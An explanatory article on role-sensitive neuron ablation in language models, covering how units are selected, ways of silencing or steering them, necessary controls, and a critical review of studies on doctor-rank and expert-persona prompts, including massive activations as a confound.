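# Role-sensitive neuron ablation in language models

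## Roles, neurons and what an ablation can show

Role-sensitive neuron ablation tests whether a language model's behaviour in a role depends on particular parts of its network. Users often begin with a role prompt, which tells the model who to be, such as "you are an expert" or "you are a medical student". The model then shows a persona, a pattern of style, attitude and behaviour that fits the part. The prompt also changes the numbers that the network computes as it produces its answer. Researchers look for the parts of the network where those numbers change most, silence them, and check whether the persona goes away. "Role" here means a persona, not a grammatical role such as agent or theme. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) uses the term "role-selective" neurons in the grammatical sense.

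A model's output alone cannot show what a role prompt does. A model told to act as a surgeon may write like one and still reach its answer exactly as it would have without the instruction. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared doctor roles of different rank to find out whether role prompts change the model's reasoning or only its way of talking. *Role-Sensitive Neurons* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an expert prompt adds knowledge or only makes the model more likely to commit to an answer. Both teams had to look inside the network, which meant deciding what counts as a part of it.

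### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to these numbers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

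Each layer makes two such updates. Attention comes first and brings in information from other tokens: through attention, the word "doctor" at the top of a prompt can affect a word three hundred tokens later. The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token by itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same division of labour, with attention routing information between tokens and the MLP refining it within one. In symbols, with h for the residual stream and the normalisation steps left out:

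h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the feed-forward blocks have added so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Ablation relies on this because a researcher can remove one term from the sum and let the rest of the computation run.

The feed-forward block divides further, into thousands of MLP neurons. Each of them has two vectors of its own. The network compares the incoming residual stream with the neuron's key vector, and the better the match, the higher the neuron's activity. It then adds the neuron's value vector to the residual stream, multiplied by that activity. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the whole block as a weighted sum:

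MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here each a is one neuron's activity and each v is its value vector. Llama 3 and many other recent models compute the activity by multiplying two match scores, but the neuron is in the same place, just before the block writes its result back. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in open models of two to four billion parameters, which is too many to inspect by hand.

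### Two meanings of "neuron"

The word "neuron" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to "a single dimension of any activation", but reserves it for MLP neurons. Liang et al. and Huang et al. use it for residual dimensions, the single coordinates of the residual stream. Here, "unit" refers to either kind when the difference does not matter.

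The difference between MLP neurons and residual dimensions often matters. Silencing an MLP neuron removes one term that one layer would have added, while silencing a residual dimension after layer 15 removes everything that the starting vector and the first fifteen layers have put on that coordinate. Layer 16 can then write to it again. Ablating 5% of the "neurons" is therefore a much blunter intervention when they are residual dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, it silences about 205 coordinates at each layer, all of them shared by the whole model.

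A single residual dimension may also be meaningless. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), nothing in the architecture ties a piece of information to one coordinate of the residual stream, quirks of training aside, so its axes could be rotated without losing information. A single MLP neuron is more likely to represent something, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and rotating those axes would change the result.

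de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how arbitrary the coordinates are. They matched each coordinate in one model with its most similar coordinate in another, using 627 sentences, and repeated the matching after a random rotation of the axes. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. That is a small drop, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation fitted for the purpose did better than the original axes, hence the "partially" in the title. For the role experiments this is modest comfort. A residual dimension that shifts under a role prompt is not a meaningless address, but there is little reason to expect it to carry the role and nothing else. Nor does an MLP neuron come with any such guarantee, since many respond to several unrelated things.

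### From two prompts to a list of units

The role experiments vary in detail around a common procedure:

1. Run the same questions through the model under two role conditions, for instance with "you are a doctor" and with no role at all.
2. Record each unit's activity and average it over the questions, separately for each condition.
3. Subtract one average from the other and rank the units by the size of the difference. Those above a chosen cutoff are the role-sensitive units.
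4. Intervene on these units while the model answers, and measure what changes.

Take an invented model with four units and three questions. Under the doctor prompt, unit A has activities of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.2, which average 2.0. Under the neutral prompt it has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.4. The difference is 1.6. The same arithmetic for the other units might give:

| Unit | Average, doctor prompt | Average, neutral prompt | Difference |
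|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, neurons A and D are role-sensitive. Suppose a researcher sets both to zero, and a judge's rating of how doctor-like the answers sound, on a scale from 0 to 10, falls from 8 to 5. A and D then seem to be responsible for the persona.

The table gives two reasons for caution. D was less active under the doctor prompt than under the neutral one, so setting it to zero moves it further from its neutral value of 1.2. If low activity in D is part of acting like a doctor, the ablation strengthens that part. C, by far the most active neuron, was not on the list, although the doctor persona may depend on it as much as the model's other behavior does.

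Liang and colleagues follow this method closely. They compare a role prompt with a neutral one, average each residual dimension over the tokens, and take the absolute difference. They then average those differences within each layer to find the most affected layers (four by default) and select the top dimensions in those layers, typically 5%. Huang and colleagues compare an expert prompt with a non-expert one and read the residual stream only at the last token, just before the answer. They use only questions where the two prompts led to different answers, keep the sign of the difference, and retain the top 0.5% of dimensions, about 20 per layer in Llama 3 8B.

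The choice of prompts and questions affects which neurons are identified as role-sensitive. Comparing a role prompt with a neutral one can pick up neurons that respond to any difference between them, including length and vocabulary. Two prompts built on the same template differ less in these ways. Keeping only the questions that the model answers differently under the two prompts probably favours neurons that affect the choice of answer over those that affect tone.

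### Ways to intervene

Setting a unit to zero is the simplest form of ablation, and it tests whether the behaviour survives without that unit's contribution. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for the network, as unit D shows. Later layers may also rarely receive a value of zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range, which makes the irrelevant component look important.

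A less disruptive method replaces the unit's activity with an average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes the information that varies across the averaged inputs and keeps what is constant, so the choice of inputs determines what the test measures. An average over neutral prompts would return unit D to 1.2 and unit A to 0.4, which is much closer to removing the role than zeroing is. Researchers can also use activation patching, which replaces the unit's activity on each question with its exact activity on the same question under the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this method because it isolates the difference between two prompts and leaves what they share unchanged.

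Clamping holds a unit at a fixed high or low value whatever the input. A high clamp can test whether the unit causes a behaviour that the prompt didn't request, but single units have a poor record in such tests. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) clamped the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to a concept. This made the output worse without steering it towards the concept, whereas adding a direction spread over many units did steer it.

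Adding a vector in this way is called steering. Huang and colleagues build their vector from the list of role-sensitive units. It holds the expert-minus-non-expert difference at the listed dimensions and zero everywhere else, and they multiply it by a strength α before adding it to the residual stream. A positive α pushes towards the expert and a negative α pushes away. Steering tests whether a push along the role difference is enough to change behaviour, and in which direction. The test needs a range of strengths, because a single value of α can make a good vector look ineffective. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of their concept vectors rose with strength, peaked, and then fell as the output broke down.

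Pruning changes the network itself by setting some of its weights to zero, and a pruning mask lists which weights to keep. Deleting all the outgoing weights of an MLP neuron has the same effect as zeroing its activity, but a mask can also cut single connections and leave the neuron otherwise intact. Researchers can also use pruning for the reverse test, finding how much of the network they can remove while keeping the persona. Some methods learn their masks during a training run. Barez and colleagues warn that these results can shift with settings such as the learning rate, which makes it risky to treat a mask as evidence of where something is located in the network.

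### Necessary, sufficient, or merely different

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers when the set is gone. It is sufficient if the set can produce the behaviour without the others. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores, where "score" means performance on the behaviour in question:

necessity = 1 − (score with the set ablated ÷ score of the intact model)

sufficiency = (score with everything outside the set ablated ÷ score of the intact model)

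In the toy model, ablating A and D lowered the rating from 8 to 5, so their necessity is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. If the rating were 2 with only A and D working normally, their sufficiency would be 2/8, or 0.25.

Many experiments use "sufficient" in a looser sense. Huang and colleagues add their vector to a model under the non-expert prompt and call this a test of sufficiency, with zeroing as the test of necessity. The rest of the network keeps running, so the vector is sufficient only in combination with it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "sufficient to restore", which is a fair description and a much weaker claim than that the units contain the persona.

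Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits. In the first, a behaviour appears only when units P and Q are both on. Switching off either one stops it, so each is necessary, but switching on P alone does nothing. In the second, either unit is enough. Switching on P alone produces the behaviour, but switching off P alone changes nothing because Q acts as a backup, as some units do in real networks. A researcher who ablated P and Q one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

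Effects do not simply add up in large sets either. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, in which ablating a single neuron typically changed the model's prediction error by less than rounding noise. Ablating neurons a hundred at a time had measurable effects. The error rose for 90% of the 50 groups, even though the members' separate effects added up to a decrease in all 50. Researchers therefore have good reason to ablate neurons in groups, but a group's effect does not show that each member is a "doctor neuron".

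A difference in a unit's activity doesn't show that the unit is necessary or sufficient for a persona. Unit A might just respond to the word "doctor" in the prompt, without anything later in the network using its output. Or its activity might be an effect of the persona and not a cause, as it would be for a unit for medical vocabulary. Griffiths and Musolesi found a similar problem with grammatical roles in small models that they trained themselves. Neurons selective for the agent of a sentence mattered in the smaller models but were a hindrance in the larger ones, although they were still selective. Conversely, a unit like C can be indispensable to a persona and show no difference in activity.

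### Controls

An ablation result is hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity and some loss is to be expected. The most basic comparison is a random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen units. In the toy model, the only other pair is B and C. If zeroing B and C lowered the rating from 8 to 4, the drop to 5 from zeroing A and D would no longer look special.

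A fair control set should match the target set in more than size. Li and Subramani draw their control units from outside the target set and also match the kinds of component. The layers should match too, since damage early in the network can affect more of the later layers. Ranking units by raw difference also tends to favor those with large activity, so the top of the list may be full of units whose ablation would do damage under any prompt. Matching the control units for typical activity would address this.

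A set of units may matter for every role even if ablating it does more harm than ablating a random set. Cross-role masking checks for this by silencing the units found for one role while the model plays another. If silencing the "surgeon" units does just as much harm when the model plays a medical student, they are not specific to the surgeon role. Li and Subramani ran the equivalent test on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating the set selected for a task did more damage than ablating a matched random set in most tasks. Yet with one of their two selection methods, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. For sets of MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

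General ability needs its own test, on tasks that should not depend on the persona, such as arithmetic or factual questions, because a model that can no longer form a sentence will also stop sounding like a doctor. Researchers hope for a selective effect, in which the target persona changes while other personas and general ability stay nearly the same. Barez and colleagues measure this with a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If silencing a set of neurons lowers the doctor persona's score by 3 points, a lawyer persona's by 2 and a general test's by 1, on comparable scales, specificity is 3/6, or 0.5.

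Researchers should also choose the units using one set of questions and test them on another. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the best single neurons scored about 6 at separating their concept from other material on the examples used to choose them, but about 2 on new examples. Some did no better than neurons picked for made-up concepts. Role-sensitive units can likewise seem more sensitive than they are, especially when the number of questions is small.

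The most convincing pattern is a double dissociation, in which silencing each set of units impairs its own role and spares the other. If silencing the doctor units impairs the doctor persona and spares the lawyer persona, the doctor persona may just be more fragile, so that any damage would impair it first. If silencing the lawyer units also impairs the lawyer persona and spares the doctor persona, fragility cannot explain both results.

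Double dissociations do occur in language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they disrupted the top 0.1% of MLP neurons and tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in other areas, and the asymmetry held for every area in both directions. The results were similar whether they replaced the neurons' activity with values from an alternative version of the problem, with an average or with zero.

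That is a high standard for the role experiments, and the comparison is not entirely fair. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the right answer, while the four-step procedure selects neurons by differences in activity. The areas Han and colleagues studied also call for different skills, whereas a doctor and a lawyer need the same grammar and much the same general knowledge, so even a real separation between two personas could be harder to see.

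## Doctors of different rank: silencing role-sensitive units in medical question answering

Liang and colleagues start from research that found that doctors at different levels use different diagnostic shortcuts and weigh evidence differently when they face the same case. They asked whether a language model also reasons differently when a prompt tells it to be a "medical student", a "resident" or an "expert doctor", or whether it only changes its wording. Some medical AI systems have several copies of a model confer under different job titles, which makes sense only if the titles change more than the tone.

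The RP-Neuron-Activated Evaluation Framework (RPNA) compares accuracy across role prompts, silences role-sensitive units, and measures how similar the model's internal activity is across roles. If each rank has its own units, silencing the resident's units should reduce accuracy more when the model plays the resident than when it plays the student.

All the questions were multiple choice and came from three medical exam datasets: MedQA (1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam), MedMCQA (4,183 from Indian entrance exams) and MMLU-Med (1,083 on subjects such as anatomy and genetics). GPT-4o wrote ten role prompts, each combining the name of the role with a description of the doctor's background and behaviour. The neutral prompt asked for the most appropriate answer to a medical question. As a further control, the team used irrelevant text such as "This is a sentence."

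### Accuracy under different roles

Liang and colleagues first checked whether role prompts change how many questions a model gets right. They tested seven of the roles on six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family from Alibaba, plus GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the role prompts moved accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with the neutral or irrelevant prompts, and on MMLU-Med there was almost no difference. Rank didn't help either. These are some of the MedQA results:

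| Model | Medical student | Resident | Expert doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The student role scored higher than the expert role in two of the three models. GPT-4o had the widest spread across the seven roles, from 78.2% to 81.1%, with the "American doctor" scoring highest.

Most of the differences between roles were not statistically significant. For pairs of roles, the team used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that only the first role got right with the number that only the second got right. If the student alone is right on 80 questions and the expert alone is right on another 80, their accuracy is identical and the test finds no difference, although the role has changed the outcome of 160 questions. Equal accuracy is therefore good evidence that a higher-ranking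 title doesn't make the model better at exam questions, but weak evidence that the model reaches its answers in the same way. The paper does not report how often two roles chose different answers, which would have been more informative.

### Choosing the units

Two formulas define the selection rule that Liang and colleagues used. At layer l, with d residual dimensions, the difference for each dimension i is:

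Δₗ[i] = | average over tokens of hₗ[i] with the role − average over tokens of hₗ[i] without it |

Each layer's score is the average of these differences:

sₗ = (Δₗ[1] + Δₗ[2] + … + Δₗ[d]) ÷ d

In the four highest-scoring layers, the researchers set the top 5% of dimensions to zero at every token, including those in the question.

Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 residual dimensions, according to *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), so the rule silences 256 dimensions in each chosen layer, or 1,024 in total. Although this is only about 0.4% of the coordinates across the model's 48 layers, the same coordinates may also carry information about the patient's symptoms or English grammar. The number of silenced dimensions is also somewhat uncertain, because the method description gives masking 1% of them (about 51 per layer) as an example, whereas the results give 5%.

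### Silencing one role's units, then another's

In Qwen2.5-32B, silencing a role's own units lowered MedQA accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for the resident (about 65 of 1,273 questions), 6.0 for the medical student (about 76) and 4.6 for the "China doctor" (about 59). The differences between roles were not significant, and Liang and colleagues report the same pattern on the other two collections.

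In the cross-role masking test, swapping the medical student's and the resident's units made no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14B model and 0.362 in the 32B model). Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has no separate circuits for the two ranks.

A non-significant difference does not show that two effects are equal. Suppose that two ways of masking led to different outcomes on 100 of the 1,273 questions. McNemar's test would reach significance only if those questions split at least 61 to 39, a gap of 22 questions, or 1.7 percentage points. The whole drop was about 5 points, so the test could miss a rank-specific effect about a third of that size. Student and resident are also adjacent ranks, so comparing a student with a chief physician would have been a harder test.

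A more serious problem lies in how the team chose the units. They compared every role with no role at all, never one rank with another. An invented example with two dimensions shows what can go wrong:

| Dimension | Neutral | Student | Resident | Student vs neutral | Resident vs neutral | Student vs resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

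If the rule keeps one dimension per role, it picks X for both. X responds to something the two role prompts share, perhaps the medical job title or just the extra text. Y separates the ranks, since it rises for the student and falls for the resident, but it is on neither list. The rule also takes absolute values, so it would lose the opposite signs even if Y were on both lists.

If X is on both lists, within-role and cross-role masking are the same intervention and must give the same result. Real lists of 256 dimensions would not be identical, but they could overlap heavily. The paper does not report the overlap, which makes the p-values hard to interpret. If the lists were mostly different and masking either one had the same effect, that would be a finding about the model, but if they were 90% identical, the result would follow largely from the selection rule.

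As a control, Liang and colleagues silenced the same proportion of random dimensions in the same range of layers. They explain beforehand that a significantly larger drop from silencing the role-sensitive units would support those units' importance, but they show the result only as bars in a chart, with no figures or significance test for the comparison. So it is unclear how much of the 5-point drop is specific to role-sensitive units, let alone to any one role.

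### How similar the roles look inside the model

The remaining tests compare the model's internal activity across roles without silencing anything. The first uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each role, it builds a table of how similar the model's representation of every question is to its representation of every other question. It then measures how well the tables for two roles, K and L, agree:

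CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence. A CKA of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly. In Qwen2.5-14B, CKA scores between doctor roles ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, with no sign of a trend from junior to senior.

These scores are less decisive than they look, because CKA is insensitive to the most obvious change a role prompt might make. CKA subtracts the average over all questions before comparing representations, so it would still be 1 if a role prompt added exactly the same vector to the representation of every question. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding such a vector. Some similarity is also inevitable because the questions are the same. Two questions about heart failure will resemble each other whether a student or a surgeon is answering.

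The second test can detect a constant shift, provided that it is large enough. Liang and colleagues plotted the final layer's representations in two dimensions, using principal component analysis, and the points for different roles overlapped heavily. They also calculated silhouette scores, which show how clearly points fall into clusters:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Well-separated clusters score close to 1 and overlapping ones close to 0. The ranks scored between 0.12 for the medical student and 0.14 for the senior medical expert, while the neutral and irrelevant prompts both scored 0.11. So the roles do not form separate groups in the final layer. But differences between questions are probably much larger than differences between roles, and they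 could obscure a small but consistent shift.

The third test tracks the difference between role and no role through the depth of the network. For each layer, the team averaged the hidden state over tokens, converted it into something resembling a probability distribution, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the distributions with and without the role, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from Q and is 0 when they are identical. In the 32B model, the role prompts stood out from the controls mainly in layers 1 to 25, and the difference had faded after layer 35. Liang and colleagues infer that roles affect early language processing but not core reasoning.

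That inference assumes that reasoning happens late in the network. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025), a study of how an assigned persona affects a model on an objective task, gives a reason to doubt this. Early feed-forward layers turned the persona's tokens into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the output. Such an effect would also be strongest in the early and middle layers. The last layers prepare the answer letter for output, so if two roles lead to the same letter, activity there should look similar even if the earlier processing differed.

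### An unexplained drop of 46 points

Before the main ablation, Liang and colleagues varied the number of layers and the share of dimensions to check that the method had an effect. The resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points, are far larger than those in the main experiment:

| Layers | Dimensions silenced per layer | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 3% | 45.7 | 49.6 | 62.4 |
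| Top 4 | 5% | 46.0 | 50.2 | 65.3 |
| Top 4 | 10% | 49.3 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Top 6 | 3% | 42.7 | 48.9 | 59.9 |
| Top 6 | 5% | 43.6 | 49.3 | 62.6 |
| Top 6 | 10% | 51.8 | 55.9 | 73.1 |
| Top 8 | 3% | 51.2 | 54.6 | 70.3 |
| Top 8 | 5% | 52.8 | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Top 8 | 10% | 54.7 | 57.4 | 75.7 |

The second row uses the same setting as the main experiment (four layers and 5%), but the MedQA score drops by 46.0 points instead of about 5. A model that started at 72%, like Qwen2.5-72B, would fall to 26%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. In the last row, even a model with a perfect score on MMLU-Med would fall to 24.3%, and a realistic one would fall far below chance, which guessing cannot explain. The team used pattern matching to find the chosen option in the model's output, so the most likely explanation is that the output often no longer contained a recognisable answer.

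The damage grew consistently with the share of dimensions ablated but not with the number of layers, so the results only partly support their description of a clear dose-response relationship. Going from four layers to six made the drop smaller at both 3% and 5%, on all three collections. In the top four layers, going from 3% to 5% added only 0.3 points to the drop on MedQA, so most of the damage came from the dimensions at the very top of the list.

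The difference between 46 points and 5 has no published explanation. The table of drops does not name the model, so the drops may come from a smaller model that is more fragile than Qwen2.5-32B. The main experiment may also have used the 1% mentioned in the method description. A labelling error is possible, since the entries look like ordinary accuracy scores, but that would mean heavier ablation improved the model's accuracy. The README for the code repository, IAAR-Shanghai's *RolePlay_LLMDoctor*, lists a script for each experiment but no result files, and doesn't mention the discrepancy. Liang and colleagues had not posted a revised version of the paper by February 2026.

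### Massive activations

One possible cause of such a collapse is unrelated to roles. In many language models, a few residual dimensions have very large values at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They loosely define them as values that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 times the median size in their hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, an older open model from Meta, they found at most four among about 40,000 values. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

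Massive activations barely depend on the text, so they act like constants, and they draw attention to the tokens that carry them. Many attention heads (the parallel parts of a layer's attention) put most of their weight on these tokens, called attention sinks, apparently as a default when there is nothing more useful to attend to.

Removing the constants can severely damage a model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at a single layer, average accuracy on five general tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Zeroing four values of about median size did no harm, and replacing the massive activations with their averages kept accuracy within 0.01 percentage points of the original. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026)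 found a similar contrast in Pythia 160M, a small open model. Zeroing its six largest activations cut accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at just under 41%.

Qwen2.5, the model family Liang and colleagues used for their ablations, also has massive activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks of 13,248 in the 7B model and 22,144 in the 32B model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 14B model, which has 48 layers, they appear at layer 5 and begin to disappear at layer 45. Any four layers that the selection rule picks are therefore likely to contain them.

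The rule could select these dimensions even if they did not respond to the role at all. It averages over tokens, and role prompts are usually longer than the neutral prompt. Assume that the 7B model's peak of 13,248 is at the first token, that the neutral prompt and question together take up 150 tokens, and that the role prompt and question take up 200. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so if both prompts begin with the same token, its value is the same in each. The averages still differ:

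with the neutral prompt: 13,248 ÷ 150 = 88.3

with the role prompt: 13,248 ÷ 200 = 66.2

difference: 22.1

In the layer that Chen and colleagues examined, 90% of the values were below about 1.4, so a difference of 22 would rank this dimension at or near the top. The assumption about the first token is reasonable, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 98.4% of the tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first. Any other prompt of the same length would have the same effect, whatever role it described.

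The residual stream also contains outlier dimensions, or outlier features, which are moderately large at many tokens, whereas massive activations are enormous at a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none coincided with the massive activations. The selection rule could favour these dimensions as well, because a 10% change in a dimension that averages 8 counts for more than a doubling in one that averages 0.5.

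If the lists did include massive activations, that would help explain several of the results. Silencing the top 3% would do nearly as much damage as silencing the top 5%, because both contain the few dimensions that matter. Every role would lose about the same amount, and swapping one role's units for another's would change little, because each list would contain the same constant dimensions. A random control would not reliably reveal the problem. If a model had two such dimensions, a random draw of 5% in each of four layers would hit at least one of them only about a third of the time.

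The main experiment is harder to explain this way. Removing these constants should lower the score by far more than 5 points, unless Qwen2.5-32B can do without them, and models vary a great deal in how much they depend on them. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) zeroed massive activations in a range of models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose from 5 to about 26 million in Mistral 7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B. With some exceptions, the damage tended to be worse in models where the large values appear suddenly, stay constant and then vanish suddenly. Qwen2.5 was not tested, but it follows that pattern, so serious harm is likely there, though this is still a guess.

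A small difference between the two sets of silenced units might explain the gap between 5 and 46 points. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disrupting a very small set of critical neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse, and that performance fell in sharp steps as more of them were disrupted. Two runs that silenced nearly the same units could therefore give very different results if only one included a critical dimension.

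The same dimensions may have inflated the similarity scores. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation in layers with very large activations, including those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation. If Liang and colleagues averaged over tokens for this test too, much of that variation could reflect the length of the question, which is the same for every role.

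A rerun could settle most of this with little effort. Replacing the selected dimensions with their averages, instead of zero, would leave the massive activations in place. If the 46-point drop then disappeared, zeroing the constants probably caused it.

### Style or reasoning

Liang and colleagues conclude that role prompts change a model's language style but not its reasoning. They measured neither directly. Their metrics are accuracy, the three comparisons of internal activity, and the accompanying statistical tests. None of these scores how a student's answer reads compared with a specialist's, so they inferred the change in style by elimination. For the same reason, they did not show that silencing the "resident" units made the model sound less like a resident. The ablation may have left the persona intact and damaged something that every answer needs.

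The accuracy result is better supported because it doesn't depend on the choice of units. Across six models, telling the model that it was a senior doctor did not reliably raise its score. That may not hold outside exams. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that medical personas shifted accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) by up to about 20% on clinical tasks, with improvements in critical care and declines in primary care. Opposite effects like these could cancel out in an average over a mixed exam.

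Multiple choice also restricts what a role can change. A model must pick an option whether it is playing a cautious student or a confident consultant, and if it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", it still gets a mark when its forced guess is right. Huang and colleagues found a change in willingness to answer when they compared expert and non-expert prompts, but such a change would hardly show in these scores.

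## Experts and non-experts: units that change willingness to answer

An ordinary multiple-choice exam makes a model pick an answer, so it doesn't show how willing the model was to answer. Huang and colleagues added a fifth option, "I am not sure", to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Their version, MMLU-E, separately measures how often the model abstains by choosing the fifth option and how often it is right when it answers.

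The prompt gives the question and its options, then the role, such as "Now you are an honest anatomy expert" or "Now you are an honest non anatomy expert", and immediately after that a request for a letter. The role names the same subject as the question, and the expert and non-expert prompts differ by little more than the word "non".

That word had a large effect. As a non-expert, Llama 3 8B abstained on 44.8% of the questions and got 38.7% of them right. As an expert, it abstained on 6.9% and got 63.0% right. The expert got more right because it answered more questions. On the questions the model answered, it was right 67.2% of the time as an expert and 69.3% as a non-expert.

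### More answers, but no more knowledge

Huang and colleagues conclude that the role changes the model's willingness to answer but not its knowledge. Their figures allow a rough check. The expert answered 37.9 percentage points more of the questions than the non-expert and got 24.4 points more of them right. If both roles gave the same answers to the questions the non-expert attempted, the expert was right on about 64% of the additional questions, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The non-expert was therefore declining many questions that the model could answer, though these were a little harder for the model than the ones the non-expert attempted.

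Results on ordinary MMLU, where the model cannot abstain, support the same conclusion. Here "confidence" means the probability the model gives to the option it chooses. On college medicine, Llama 3 8B was 69.9% accurate as a non-expert and 69.4% accurate as an expert, while its confidence rose from 68.1% to 71.3%. On business ethics, Mistral 7B was 62.0% accurate in both roles, but its confidence rose from 71.5% to 78.3%.

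Other researchers have found similar separations between confidence and accuracy in larger models. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate how many questions out of ten they would get right. The models gave higher estimates when playing an expert than when playing a layman, though their accuracy was similar. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence in Gemma 4 31B predicts whether the model will answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Expert prompts can also reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompt and to 66.3% with the longest.

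The main MMLU-E experiment is limited in what it can show about knowledge because its prompt gives the role after the question. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the question in exactly the same way for both roles, and the role can affect only the last few tokens. An expert role placed before the question might change how the model processes a question about anatomy, but this experiment can't test that.

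A chat version of the test avoids this problem by putting the role in the system message, ahead of the question. Huang and colleagues also tried a plainer instruction, with the role still after the question. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share of questions answered gives the accuracy figures for these two formats:

| Prompt format | Non-expert abstains | Expert abstains | Non-expert accuracy when answering | Expert accuracy when answering |
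|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 44.8% | 6.9% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Plain instruction | 53.8% | 22.9% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Chat | 18.0% | 5.9% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

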